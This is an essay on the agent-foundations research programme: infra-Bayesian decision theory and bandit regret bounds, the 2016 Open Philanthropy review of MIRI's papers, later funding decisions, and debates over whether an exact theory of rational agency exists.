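Averaging over the set in this way is risky if someone cleverer than the agent chooses which distribution applies. In Gelb's example, Omega knows the answers to two yes-or-no questions and can predict how people will answer them. Bob, a Bayesian, thinks each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, and he assumes that Omega's choice of question is unrelated to whether he is right. Omega offers him a bet on one question. He gains $1.10 if he is right and loses $1 if he is wrong, so he expects to gain 5 cents and accepts. But Omega picks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one.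 This happens three-quarters of the time, so Bob loses 47.5 cents on average. An infra-Bayesian agent makes no assumption about how Omega chooses, sees that the worst case is a loss, and refuses.

Bob could also refuse if he had a hypothesis that described Omega correctly. The example assumes he has none, which is reasonable if Omega is too complicated for Bob to model. Gelb quotes Kosoy's remark that Bayesian agents have a "dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity".

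An infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst only about what a hypothesis leaves open, so planning for the worst case need not paralyse it. It can have many hypotheses, each with an ordinary prior probability, and some of them limit how likely it is that, say, someone has a stroke in the next few seconds. It could also learn that every second digit in a sequence is a 1, and profit from that, even if the other digits come from a process that it could never model.

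### Newcomb's problem

A hypothesis can also leave open what a predictor has predicted. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* (Gelb, 2025) treats a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is never wrong. The model measures loss on a scale where 0 means leaving with $1,000,000 and 1 means leaving with $1,000. If the agent does something the predictor did not expect, the situation contradicts itself, and the model assigns it a loss of 0, so it never makes an option look worse.

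| | One box predicted | Two boxes predicted | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 0 | Contradiction: 0 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | Contradiction: 0 | 1 | 1 |

The agent takes one box. If it plays repeatedly and has this model among its hypotheses, it can keep its regret low only by learning to take one box.

The same method works for a blackmail problem on which evidential decision theory does badly. There is a 1% chance that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. A perfect predictor who knows whether you have termites sends you a letter demanding $1,000, but only if you have no termites and will pay, or you have termites and won't pay. People who pay such letters get one whenever they have no termites, so they lose $10,990 on average (99% of $1,000 plus 1% of $1,000,000). People who refuse lose $10,000 on average. The infra-Bayesian agent refuses, whereas evidential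 decision theory recommends paying, because once you have the letter, paying is evidence that you have no termites.

Gelb also found a problem that the method gets wrong. In this version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills box B only if she expects you to take just that box when you see it full. The best policy is to take just box B when it is full. But if the predictor expected you to take both, box B is empty, and you never face the choice that could contradict her prediction. The empty box therefore remains the worst case whatever you would have done with a full one. The agent learns to expect an empty box and has no reason to prefer the better policy. If the predictor sometimes fills the box by mistake, an agent that plays for long enough learns the better policy.

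Gelb states an exact condition, pseudocausality, that rules out problems of this kind. Gelb also states a theorem that the method does as well as possible in the long run when the condition holds. This is an advance on functional decision theory, which requires a diagram of mathematical dependence that nobody knows how to produce. With this method, the agent can learn from repeated play how outcomes depend on its policy, as long as one of its hypotheses describes the dependence. The theorem doesn't help with MacAskill's bomb, which the agent faces only once.

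### One regret bound, stated exactly

The newest result is about bandits, problems named after slot machines, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options called arms. In Kosoy and Pathak (2026), *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, the learner doesn't know the true hypothesis h\*, which gives a set of distributions h\*(x) for each arm x. Each round t goes as follows:

1. The learner picks an arm xₜ.
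2. An adversary picks any distribution from h\*(xₜ).
3. The learner sees an outcome yₜ drawn from that distribution.
4. The learner receives the reward r(xₜ, yₜ).

Let V\* be the highest average reward per round that any arm guarantees against every choice the adversary could make. The regret after T rounds is

R_T = T·V\* − E[r(x₁, y₁) + … + r(x_T, y_T)].

Kosoy and Pathak study a linear case. The arms form a ball, and so do the outcomes. The reward is linear, and each hypothesis consists of linear equations that relate the arm to the average outcome. The solutions must also not come too close to merely touching the edge of the outcome ball, and a number S between 0 and 1 measures how well they avoid this. The theorem states that a single policy achieves

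R_T ≤ Õ(√T)

for every T and every true hypothesis in the class, in a running time that is polynomial in T and in the length of the problem's description. The symbol Õ hides logarithmic factors and a factor that is polynomial in the numbers of dimensions, the range of the rewards and 1/S. No learner can improve on √T except in such factors.

If the hidden factor were $1, the learner would fall short of the guarantee by at most 1 cent a round over 10,000 rounds, and by at most a tenth of a cent a round over a million. But the guarantee itself may be low. Suppose tails tickets for the coin cost 35 cents, and the learner can buy one or pass in each round. Buying guarantees an average gain of 5 cents a round. If the coin actually lands tails 70% of the time, buying gains an average of 35 cents, yet a learner that averages only 5 cents has no regret by this definition.

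The algorithm keeps a region of outcomes that it treats as possible and plays the arm with the best worst case within it. It enlarges the region whenever the average outcome falls too far outside, which happens only a few times. Kosoy and Pathak first proved a bound of about T^(2/3), using fixed-length blocks in which the algorithm plays a single arm. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, given their notes, improved this to √T by ending a block as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Over a million rounds, that lowers the bound from about 10,000 to about 1,000, ignoring hidden factors.

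They also proved that several slightly more general versions are NP-hard, so no fast algorithm can solve them unless P equals NP. One version replaces the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle. In most of these cases, finding the best arm is hard even for a learner who knows the true hypothesis.

### Physicalism

Like AIXI, a bandit learner is still separate from its environment. Kosoy and Appel tried to remove this boundary in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021). Their agent's hypotheses describe the physical world and the results of computations together, and a construction called the bridge transform determines which computations the world runs. The agent can then locate itself wherever the world runs its program. Its preferences also depend on which computations run, not on what it observes.

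*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) uses 7 × 9 to illustrate what it means for the world to run a computation. The world has computed the product only if something in it depends on the answer, as happens when someone works it out on a calculator or arranges 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

The main purpose was to correct a strange bias in AIXI-like agents, which judge a theory's simplicity by how briefly it describes their own observations. "If every pixel in my camera turns the same colour, a constant of physics will double" is short in those terms, so the agent gives it far too much weight. Picking out those pixels in the language of physics would take a very long description, so a physicalist agent gives the theory little weight.

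The 2021 version had a serious defect, because every hypothesis it produced allowed for the world to be running all computations. If an agent wanted to prevent one, such as a simulation of someone suffering, the worst case would include that computation whatever the agent did. David Matolcsi called the resulting principle, monotonicity, a problem in the title of a 2023 post listed in LessWrong's *Agent foundations* index. Ogren's new definition removes the problem by starting from the possibilities in which the world runs as few computations as it can.

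Ogren argues that the framework also deals with embedded agency, rewards the agent can't observe and several other problems, and that this would be a surprising coincidence if the framework hadn't captured something fundamental. Supporters of logical induction can make a similar argument, but they have proofs that the desirable properties follow from one criterion. Some of the benefits on Ogren's list follow directly from how Kosoy and Appel set up the framework. For example, an agent with no special boundary around it has no boundary problem, but that doesn't show that it can learn where it is or act well once it knows. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2024), one of the few applications of the framework, called it "still somewhat tentative".

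### Whether the sharper questions helped

The restatements seem to have helped a good deal with bandits. Kosoy's 2023 report listed two open questions: how to extend her bandit results to reinforcement learning, where actions have lasting effects, and how much computation the learner needs. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) proved a regret bound proportional to √T, apart from logarithmic factors, and left both questions open. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extended the theory to a basic form of reinforcement learning, and Kosoy and Pathak answered the computation question for a special case in 2026. Each paper began with a question that an earlier one had stated. The 2014 request for a "satisfactory" account of logical counterfactuals led to no similar series of papers.

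Soares had argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that adding people to a programme helps little. Kosoy replied that her agenda has many problems people could work on in parallel, and a later comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* still reported more such problems than researchers. Lack of money is one obstacle to adding researchers. In an undated funding request, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy described her group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), as a team of two that had spent about $400,000 in a year. She asked for money to hire a third researcher but raised none. Pathak has since published as a member of CORAL, with funding from the British government's research agency ARIA and the foundation Coefficient Giving.

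Restating the questions moved some of their vagueness into the choice of framework. Kosoy's report describes two other ways to get guarantees when no hypothesis is true. One is to compare the learner's performance with how close the best hypothesis comes to the truth, and the other is to exploit special properties of priors that favour simple hypotheses. A regret bound can't settle which kind of guarantee we should want. Kosoy judges a framework by whether the theory built on it is rich, connects with other fields, explains things and proves useful. This test is sensible, but it takes years and leaves room for disagreement.

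A regret bound's usefulness also depends on the hypotheses it covers. The hypothesis that anything might happen is always true, but it guarantees so little that almost any behaviour satisfies the bound. To get a useful guarantee, the agent needs a true hypothesis that describes much of the world and is practical to compute with. Kosoy therefore wants a prior that favours simple hypotheses, allows fast learning and is "sufficiently rich to contain sophisticated models applicable to the real-world". Nobody has defined "sufficiently rich", just as nobody had defined "satisfactory" in 2014, but researchers can now prove bounds for small classes of hypotheses while they look for a better class.

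Most of the people who use infra-Bayesianism have worked with Kosoy. Gelb wrote her introductions for MIRI and then CORAL, and Kosoy mentored the work on quantum mechanics. There are signs of interest elsewhere, such as a commenter on one of Gelb's posts who was already using sets of probabilities and the worst-case rule in research related to AIXI. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports an advantage in the worst case, which is the case these agents plan for.

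An obvious objection is that this work is far from the systems people build. A language model isn't choosing points in a ball subject to linear equations, and the hardness results show that even small changes to that problem can make it intractable. Kosoy replies that we need some theory to extrapolate from experiments to new scales and situations. She also thinks a theory can help people who never calculate with it. It is much easier to reason about engines, even informally, if you know what heat, work and entropy are.

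This is a good argument for having some theory, but a theory of heat helps engine designers because engines obey it. Kosoy thinks it plausible that neural networks already learn with something like the prior she is looking for. If so, a theory of deep learning would be another way to find it. She gave that work low priority in 2023 because many academics were already doing it and a breakthrough might make AI more capable. The UK's AI Security Institute now lists how training shapes generalisation as a research area in its *Learning Theory* agenda. Kosoy was fairly optimistic that her own programme would lead to a solution to alignment, but found it much harder to say whether it would arrive in time.

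## The 2016 outside review of the research

In 2016 the foundation Open Philanthropy was considering a grant that would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers, and it first asked experts to assess MIRI's work. No other outside test of agent foundations has been as detailed. MIRI sent five results from the previous eighteen months:

- Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on reflection in a proof assistant
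- Kosoy's unfinished draft on optimal predictors
- *Inductive Coherence*, on the probabilities of logically related claims
- *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, on forecasting when answers arrive late
- logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up

The foundation had asked MIRI to favour newer staff, because it wanted to know what an extra researcher might contribute. It also wanted to avoid older work done with Paul Christiano, who was now one of the foundation's four technical advisors. The others were Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, all AI researchers. Two of the four reviewed each written paper, and the foundation also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. MIRI wanted to keep logical induction confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who managed the foundation's work on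 AI risk, reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. At the end, the advisors and the foundation's staff discussed the research for a day.

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made "relatively limited progress" and that its agenda had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other research the foundation might support. It was tentative about the second conclusion, and some advisors thought a version of the research could be valuable. But the advisors strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within twenty years. They compared the combined output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and thought a supervised student would do substantially better.

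The foundation therefore gave MIRI $500,000 instead of $1.5 million a year for two years. It gave that much partly because it doubted its own judgement. Few people were qualified to assess the work, and Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest, was the most optimistic of the advisors. The foundation also wanted to recognise MIRI for drawing early attention to the alignment problem and for the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review.

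A MIRI donor who knew doctoral students in mathematics at Oxford thought the comparison with a student was unfair. The donor would have been delighted if a student left alone for three years had come back with these results, and thought that framing a new problem mathematically was much of the achievement. One of the advisors replied that the reviewers had cared a lot about this kind of theory-building and had asked whether MIRI's definitions suited the questions behind them, and the donor conceded the point.

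### Why these properties?

The foundation published the reviews in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). Some of the objections are about how MIRI had posed its problems. One outside reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* wrote that it was unclear why the properties the paper asked for were the "right" ones. For example, the reviewer asked why anyone should care about one condition, which concerns sequences in which each claim implies the next.

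This reviewer thought such a theory might describe how people with limited time estimate probabilities, or help them do it better. The conditions didn't seem useful for either purpose, because they gave no obvious way to include what someone already believes, and no reason to think that the probability of a claim that can't be proved or disproved in arithmetic would be useful. The reviewer liked the general area and thought the theorems seemed correct, so the complaint was mostly about the choice of problem.

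Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, did not directly answer the question about the conditions. He responded to the same reviewer's broader remark that MIRI's researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities". He wrote that MIRI deliberately looked for questions that didn't suit the field's established methods, hoping that some deep problems were merely awkward for those methods rather than especially hard.

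A second reviewer wanted natural examples in which the paper's algorithm gave sensible probabilities and older methods didn't. Soares agreed that the paper lacked such examples and offered one. The standard set of axioms for arithmetic is infinite. If a method treats the axioms as independent and gives each a probability of 99%, the chance that the first thousand are all true is about 1 in 23,000, and the chance that all of them are true is zero. Such a method can't calculate what is likely if the axioms hold, because that would require dividing by zero. The paper's algorithm gives a positive probability to all the axioms being true together.

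This is an advantage, but it doesn't help with the reviewer's example, a remote digit of π. MIRI had left that kind of pattern to the other paper, *Asymptotic Convergence*.

A reviewer of *Asymptotic Convergence* thought its model fitted neither of the situations it might describe. If a forecaster is predicting computations of a single kind, delays in getting the answers hardly matter, because enough eventually arrive to estimate a frequency. If there are several kinds, the forecaster needs some information about which kind comes next, and the reviewer couldn't find any in the model. Soares replied that the forecaster is supposed to face every computation, in what he admitted was a "weird setup". It is as if someone ran all possible programs a little at a time and announced each result when a program stopped. The forecaster sees the program's number and how long it ran, and has to learn which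 results it can predict.

His main defence was that neither paper was compelling on its own. He was interested in the conflict between their methods, and the attempt to combine those methods led to logical induction. He counted the two papers as a single result, but the reviewers assessed them separately. One advisor did notice the connection and wrote that MIRI's difficulty in reconciling the two ideas was perhaps more interesting than *Inductive Coherence* itself.

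MIRI published a more general criterion within months, so the reviewers had good reason to doubt that the conditions they reviewed were the right ones. But Soares was also right that the two papers were leading to further results, which nobody could have learned by checking their theorems.

### Eventual guarantees and existing systems

Other objections concerned relevance. The guarantees in both papers are asymptotic, so they describe what a method does eventually. An advisor pointed out that a program could satisfy the conditions in *Inductive Coherence* and still treat an unproved statement as certain, as long as it corrected this after more computation. A program that missed some patterns but measured its uncertainty accurately might be safer. The advisor wanted to know whether a particular system is behaving reasonably with the computing power it has.

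The advisor's example of good research was a correction to Q-learning, a method by which programs learn from trial and error how valuable each action is. These programs rely on their highest estimate, which tends to be too high. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The higher of the two is then 1 three times in four and −1 otherwise, so it averages 0.5. Researchers developed double Q-learning, a version of the method that fixes this overestimation and also performs better in practice.

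The same advisor thought results like MIRI's would come more easily from studying a real system. The Go program AlphaGo estimates its chance of winning from each position. If it can win from one position, it can also win from any position where it can move to that one, and its estimates should reflect this. This resembles the consistency MIRI wanted between logical claims. The advisor expected it to be fairly easy to prove that AlphaGo's estimates would become more consistent with more computing power.

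Soares agreed that work like double Q-learning was valuable, but he expected machine learning researchers to do it without MIRI. He thought the real disagreement was about whether basic research could change what kind of AI people build, and whether developers could make a very capable system safe without understanding the principles of its reasoning. He was more pessimistic than the advisors about the second question.

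The reviewers also objected to how long the algorithms take to run. The one in *Inductive Coherence* takes doubly exponential time, which can mean 2^(2^n) steps at stage n, or about 10^308 steps at stage 10. A reviewer of the other paper found it "rather intriguing if not self-defeating" to assume unlimited computing power when the problem comes from a shortage of it. Soares answered that MIRI was starting from ideals such as Solomonoff's and working toward practical methods. Those ideals are uncomputable, so he took "doubly exponential" mainly as a sign that an algorithm was computable.

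Working in that order is reasonable, but it doesn't fully answer the reviewer. Solomonoff's predictor was meant to show what ideal prediction would be with unlimited computing power, whereas a theory of logical uncertainty is supposed to describe a reasoner with limited computing power. A theorem about what happens after unlimited thinking may leave out how to reason within those limits, which is what made the problem interesting.

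The advisors who read the proof-assistant paper doubted its relevance for a different reason. They thought AI systems would probably rely more on rules of thumb than on proofs. One still rated the paper about as promising as other proposed safety research, and thought its assumptions about future AI were less likely to be true but would make it more clearly relevant if they were. The other rated it "less promising than usual".

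### Gaps in a proof, and an exception

*Asymptotic Convergence* received the harshest technical criticism. One outside reviewer found several gaps in the proof of its main theorem and wrote that "the validity of the results cannot be established", though the gaps could probably be fixed with considerable effort. In one step, the proof picks out a sequence of forecasts and treats each outcome as unknown when the sequence reaches it. But the length of the sequence depends partly on later outcomes, so the fact that the sequence continues could reveal information about them. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and Jessica Taylor, one of the paper's authors, posted clarifications.

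The other outside reviewer thought that a competent graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two". The first reviewer estimated a couple of weeks for an expert, and a month or two to write up a correct argument. Soares agreed that the algorithm was easy to come up with. He later said that the proof had taken less than a week, and that the impressive part was Scott Garrabrant's realisation that these were the two abilities to formalise and that they conflicted.

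But the reviewers weren't always right about the paper either. The first complained that it ignored the standard method of weighting forecasters by their past scores. Soares pointed out that the paper's central example, with its ever longer runs of identical claims, was designed to defeat that method. The reviewers also disagreed about earlier work. One knew of no other paper on unbounded delays, while the other cited two and wrote that MIRI's researchers had misdescribed one of them.

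The proof-assistant paper was the exception. Its outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, because it required both knowledge of mathematical logic and skill in building software. Someone with that background could probably finish the implementation in well under a year, but planning it had taken some conceptual leaps. The reviewer called the paper an important milestone and exceptionally well written. One advisor disliked its direction but still thought it was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of.

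This paper also had the clearest problem. One advisor thought its example of an operating system that must never overwrite a file was natural, and the reviewers could ask how much of that task Fallenstein and Kumar had completed. The outside reviewer mainly criticized them for not having built the self-updating program yet, which is a definite next step. By contrast, reviewers of the papers on logical uncertainty kept asking why MIRI had chosen its conditions. But a single paper can't show that the difference came from how the problems were posed. Kumar already had experience with proof assistants, and he and Fallenstein were contributing to an established subject, which could also explain it.

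### Predicting a disappointing review

Before the reviews came in, Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation for the foundation, asked MIRI what it expected the reviewers to think. Soares gave these probabilities for the outside reviewers:

| Paper | Bad | "Meh" | Good | Actual reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive Coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | Unexcited |
| Asymptotic Convergence | 35% | 57% | 8% | Mostly critical |
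| Optimal Predictors | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
| Proof-assistant paper | 25% | 65% | 10% | Strong praise |

He gave *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, which isn't in the table, at least a 40% chance of a good review. MIRI had submitted the paper, but the foundation didn't review it. Soares later explained only that it hadn't met the foundation's other criteria. The foundation may have left it out to avoid a conflict of interest, because Christiano had helped invent the reflective oracles that the paper uses.

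The exclusion matters because economists had stated the grain of truth problem long before MIRI worked on it. Reviewers could have compared the solution with the condition in the economists' theorem and perhaps found the faults that became known only in 2025. Instead, three of the four papers they read proposed new definitions for problems that had no agreed test of success.

MIRI also warned the foundation that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not the research had made substantial progress. If that was true, a disappointing review would be only weak evidence that the research was poor. Suppose such reviewers would be disappointed by good research 80% of the time and by poor research 95% of the time. Someone who starts out thinking the research is equally likely to be good or poor should put the chance that it is good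 at about 46% after a disappointing review and 80% after a favourable one.

But the reviewers gave reasons for their verdicts, and predicting that people will be unimpressed doesn't answer those reasons. Soares predicted some of them very well, including the complaint that *Asymptotic Convergence* ignored standard simplifications. However, he wrote that he would be "quite surprised" if reviewers found serious technical flaws, and one of them did find gaps in a proof. He also agreed with many of the criticisms. The paper did lack natural examples, which is a weakness even though MIRI expected an unfavourable review.

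The warning also makes the research harder to defend. Dewey had worked with MIRI before and studied the agenda for 100 hours, and he still wasn't convinced. One critic said that if even Dewey lacked the necessary understanding, MIRI began to look like a mystical tradition. Soares took some of the blame because he had let Dewey's questions focus on which specific AI failure each topic would prevent, though MIRI mostly didn't choose its topics that way. Halfway through the review, Dewey wrote up what he had learned, and Soares found many misunderstandings.

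Soares and the foundation had also misunderstood each other about the low probabilities in the table. According to Soares, the foundation took him to mean that the outside reviewers' opinions wouldn't be very informative, whereas he meant that these papers were poor evidence of MIRI's technical ability. He was therefore surprised when the foundation gave weight to its own advisors' opinions of the papers. This supports his view that the review was partly a failure of communication. But much of what he had struggled to communicate was why these problems mattered, which is harder to explain when the problems have no test of success.

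### Dewey's assessment in 2017

Dewey wrote in 2017 that he accepted much of the case for highly reliable agent design, the core of the 2014 agenda. He agreed that Solomonoff induction, AIXI and causal decision theory don't satisfactorily describe how an AI system should reason, and that some mistakes in designing an advanced system could be catastrophic. He also thought that research driven by a sense of confusion had an excellent record in other sciences. But he gave this research only about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI, even if it reached maturity and there was little other alignment research. Taking the alternatives into account, he lowered this to about 10%.

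Dewey's main reason for the first figure was the lack of a precedent. He understood MIRI to be looking for a set of axioms that completely describes some aspect of good reasoning. He knew of no case in which people had used such a description to fix a problem in an AI system or to design a system that avoided the problem. AIXI and Solomonoff induction were the closest candidates, and neither seemed to have been used in this way, though two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work. He said he would be most likely to change his mind if someone applied such a theory successfully.

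Soares replied that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas the field was already using, such as a preference for simple hypotheses and a search through possible plans. He thought Shannon, Turing, Bayes and Judea Pearl were better precedents. For example, machine learning researchers use probability theory to justify and analyse their methods, and he hoped a theory of logical uncertainty would be useful in a similar way.

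Probability theory is a good example of a useful general theory, since it rests on a few axioms and people use it to design AI systems. Anyone can calculate with it in simple cases and use the results to check whether a practical method is close to the ideal. Logical induction doesn't yet offer that kind of help, because its algorithm is too slow to run and its guarantees don't apply to any particular day. Soares's reply shows that a general theory can be useful, which Dewey hadn't denied, but it doesn't show that MIRI was close to one.

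Dewey was also struck by how few AI researchers supported the work. MIRI's position outside academia and its unusual papers could explain some of this. But researchers elsewhere had taken up other topics that MIRI had proposed, including corrigibility, which Dewey took as a sign that poor communication wasn't the whole explanation. Corrigibility may have attracted researchers because MIRI had listed conditions for the shutdown button problem that others could test their proposals against. But "Logical Induction" also gave an exact criterion, so exactness alone doesn't attract researchers.

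By contrast, after talking to a few philosophers who had studied MIRI's decision theory seriously, he was fairly sure that it was a very significant step forward for philosophical decision theory. It had won few supporters among professional philosophers, which he blamed on social barriers and poor communication. He acknowledged that the same problems might explain why AI researchers had not embraced the rest of the agenda, but he knew of no similar group of informed outsiders who thought highly of that work.

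He lowered the figure from 20% to 10% because an alternative seemed more promising to him, which was to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He argued that even a vague understanding of people would be enough for such a system to guess that its user doesn't want to die, and to ask when it was unsure. If early systems went wrong in ways that required a deeper theory, he expected that researchers would often be able to notice this in time. He admitted that these arguments were loose and that little work had been done on the approach.

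Dewey wanted someone to work on the agenda even with a 10% chance of it being very helpful, because few others would fund it. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for that work.

### Later grants

That October, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) announced a grant to MIRI of $3.75 million over three years. The main reason was a "very positive review" of logical induction by a machine learning researcher whom others in the field regarded as outstanding. The foundation hadn't previously found anyone with similar qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. Its advisors on balance remained sceptical, but the foundation now had more confidence that the research had some chance of being extremely valuable. It had also made other AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a strong endorsement.

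The foundation's reasoning fits the earlier calculation, in which a favourable review carries much more weight than a disappointing one. It also supports Soares's claim that the two papers on logical uncertainty were steps toward something better. But the evidence was one person's opinion, and nobody outside the foundation could examine it. A philosopher of science who studies how funders choose projects wrote to ask the foundation for its criteria. The foundation replied that it had based its decision largely on the reviewer's reasoning, which it didn't have permission to share.

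The philosopher objected that a single reviewer may be biased or miss something, and that a panel would have been safer. No journal had published "Logical Induction", and the grant was more than double what the European Research Council typically gives a promising young scientist. A defender replied that the foundation looks for neglected ideas that a panel might reject, and that no established group of experts existed for research like this. These points may justify relying on one person's judgement, but they don't explain why the foundation couldn't publish an anonymous summary of the reasons. In 2016 it explained at length why it was giving MIRI only $500,000, but it gave much less explanation for a later grant more than seven times as large.

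After the 2016 review, a critic of MIRI bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that the foundation's next assessment would not be more favourable, with the money going to the winner's chosen charity. The bigger grant settled the bet in Shulman's favour, and he gave the money to MIRI.

According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the foundation usually avoided providing more than half of an organisation's budget, and the grant depended on MIRI's ability to raise the other half elsewhere. The foundation added $2.65 million over two years in 2019 and $7.7 million over two years in 2020. MIRI (2020) expected the foundation's money to cover about 60% of its budget for 2020 and 2021. The four grants totalled about $14.6 million.

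These later decisions involved no new published review of the research. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2019 that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before. It said the same in 2020, when it based the amount on the combined judgements of a committee. The grants supported MIRI as a whole, and MIRI had kept most of its new results private since 2018. The increase in funding is therefore weak evidence that anyone had become more confident in the 2014 agenda.

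## Whether there is an exact theory of agency to find

In 2017 Daniel Dewey doubted that an exact description of good reasoning would help anyone build safe AI. Some critics go further and doubt that such a description exists. If they are right, researchers had trouble making their problems exact because agency has no exact theory, and more care would not have helped.

### Momentum and fitness

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, made this case in September 2018. *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page about the dispute that followed, credits him with the phrase "realism about rationality". He used it for the mindset of seeing intelligence as more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness.

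Momentum is mass times velocity. Physicists can calculate it for any object and prove that the total stays the same when objects collide. Fitness is roughly an organism's expected number of descendants. Biology makes little sense without the idea, but no biologist can write a short formula that calculates a beetle's fitness from its traits, because the answer depends on nearly everything about the beetle and its environment. Ngo saw no reason to think that such a formula exists.

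He expected intelligence to be like fitness, because human and animal minds are messy, and so are neural networks, the closest imitation of them so far. This made him sceptical of ideas such as an ideal decision theory, or a single correct degree of confidence for a reasoner to have, given its evidence and limited computing power.

Abram Demski replied that he also thought rationality was more like fitness, and that this was no reason to stop studying it. Biologists needed the theory of evolution even though fitness has no formula, and they have built exact results on it. One is kin selection, which explains why animals help their relatives. In its simplest form, a gene for helping spreads if r × b > c, where c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number its relative gains, and r measures how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is 1/2, so a gene for giving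 up one offspring spreads if the sibling gains more than two. The rule is exact, but biologists have to measure b and c.

Ngo then narrowed his claim to the limiting case of perfect rationality. We can say that one animal is fitter than another, but it isn't clear what a perfectly fit animal would be. Perfect rationality may make no more sense, and he thought work on AIXI and logical induction was mostly about that limit. Demski partly agreed, but said that logical induction moves away from the limit because it describes a reasoner with limited computing power that improves over time. He thought researchers had inherited perfect rationality from decision theory and were trying to make it more realistic. Ngo doubted that this would make much progress if the idea they started from was incoherent.

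Logical induction gives each of them some support, since it limits the traders' computing power but guarantees nothing except in the long run.

Vanessa Kosoy disagreed with Ngo more directly. Kosoy argued that a particular brain is like the coastline of Africa, which nobody expects a short equation to describe, because Africa is one continent among countless possible ones. But we can reasonably expect a fairly simple theory of how continents form. Intelligence in general is more like physics, or even more fundamental, because it is what allows anyone to discover physics. Kosoy therefore expects a simple general theory of intelligence, with messier theories above it for particular computers and environments.

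This is a good reason to expect a simple theory of something, but that theory might not answer the questions people have about real machines. Kosoy compares it to complexity theory, which can show that a problem has no fast general solution but usually can't show a programmer which program to write. Even if a theory like that were exact, most questions about real machines could still require the messier theories.

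### Building on a rough theory

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, asked what people could build with a theory of rationality. Engineers build complicated things in layers. A programmer who types x + y doesn't think about the machine code that adds the numbers, and whoever wrote that code didn't think about individual transistors. This works only if each layer almost never fails, because the people working above it can't keep checking it. A rough theory can support conclusions drawn directly from it. For example, anyone who understands natural selection can work out that overusing antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria. But Shah doubted that a rough theory could support further conclusions built on those.

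*Something like realism about rationality* breaks his argument into three premises:

1. It is very hard to use an imprecise theory to build things two or more levels above it.
2. Real advanced AI systems are two or more levels above mathematical theories of embedded agents.
3. Those theories will always be imprecise.

Shah held the second and third premises with weak confidence. He counted two levels because MIRI's theory would have to change how people do machine learning, and machine learning would then have to produce a safe system. Demski accepted that he and Shah disagreed about whether anyone could find a theory precise enough for this. According to a guess on the wiki page, Demski would reject the third premise, while Soares and Yudkowsky would reject the first. If so, MIRI's researchers disagreed about whether their work had to end in a precise theory.

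Daniel Filan, who expects a theory of limited reasoners about as neat as electromagnetism, also objected to the first premise. He argued that people have built governments on the theory of liberalism, and that management advice has made companies in developing countries more productive, although neither theory is at all exact. Shah answered that both examples were only one level above the theories. Filan also thought that a theory could support several layers if it came with error estimates. A computer keeps working when a few transistors fail because its designers allowed for this. Shah agreed that error estimates would help, but would be surprised if theories of embedded agents came with estimates tight enough to be useful.

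A premise about levels is hard to test when nobody has said how to count them. A government could be one level above liberalism, or three if we count the constitution and the laws passed under it. Error estimates, such as Kosoy's regret bounds, are easier to check, and logical induction has nothing similar. So by Filan's standard, Kosoy's results on bandits are a better base to build on, though they cover a much smaller problem.

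### Four arguments for the same research

By 2020 the two sides had argued at length without agreeing on what they disagreed about. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, tried to sort this out. They found four different arguments for MIRI's research, and each implies its own test of success:

| Argument | Claim | What would count as success |
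|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | The research has some value for AI safety | An insight that helps someone avoid or recognise a flaw |
| Deconfusion | People can't align advanced AI while they are this confused about agency | Clearer thinking about agency, with or without an exact theory |
| Precise specification | An exact theory would let people build an advanced agent they understand | A working design and good reasons to trust it |
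| Prediction | An exact theory would let people foresee roughly what any agent will do | Correct forecasts about systems that others built by other methods |

The first argument is the easiest to defend because it makes no comparison with other research. Wei Dai has said that decision theory helps people understand how an AI system that makes decisions in a flawed way might fail. But Dai also stopped working on decision theory, partly out of concern that it could make AI more capable. The other three arguments are much more ambitious, since they imply that this kind of safety research is the most important and that alignment is impossible without it.

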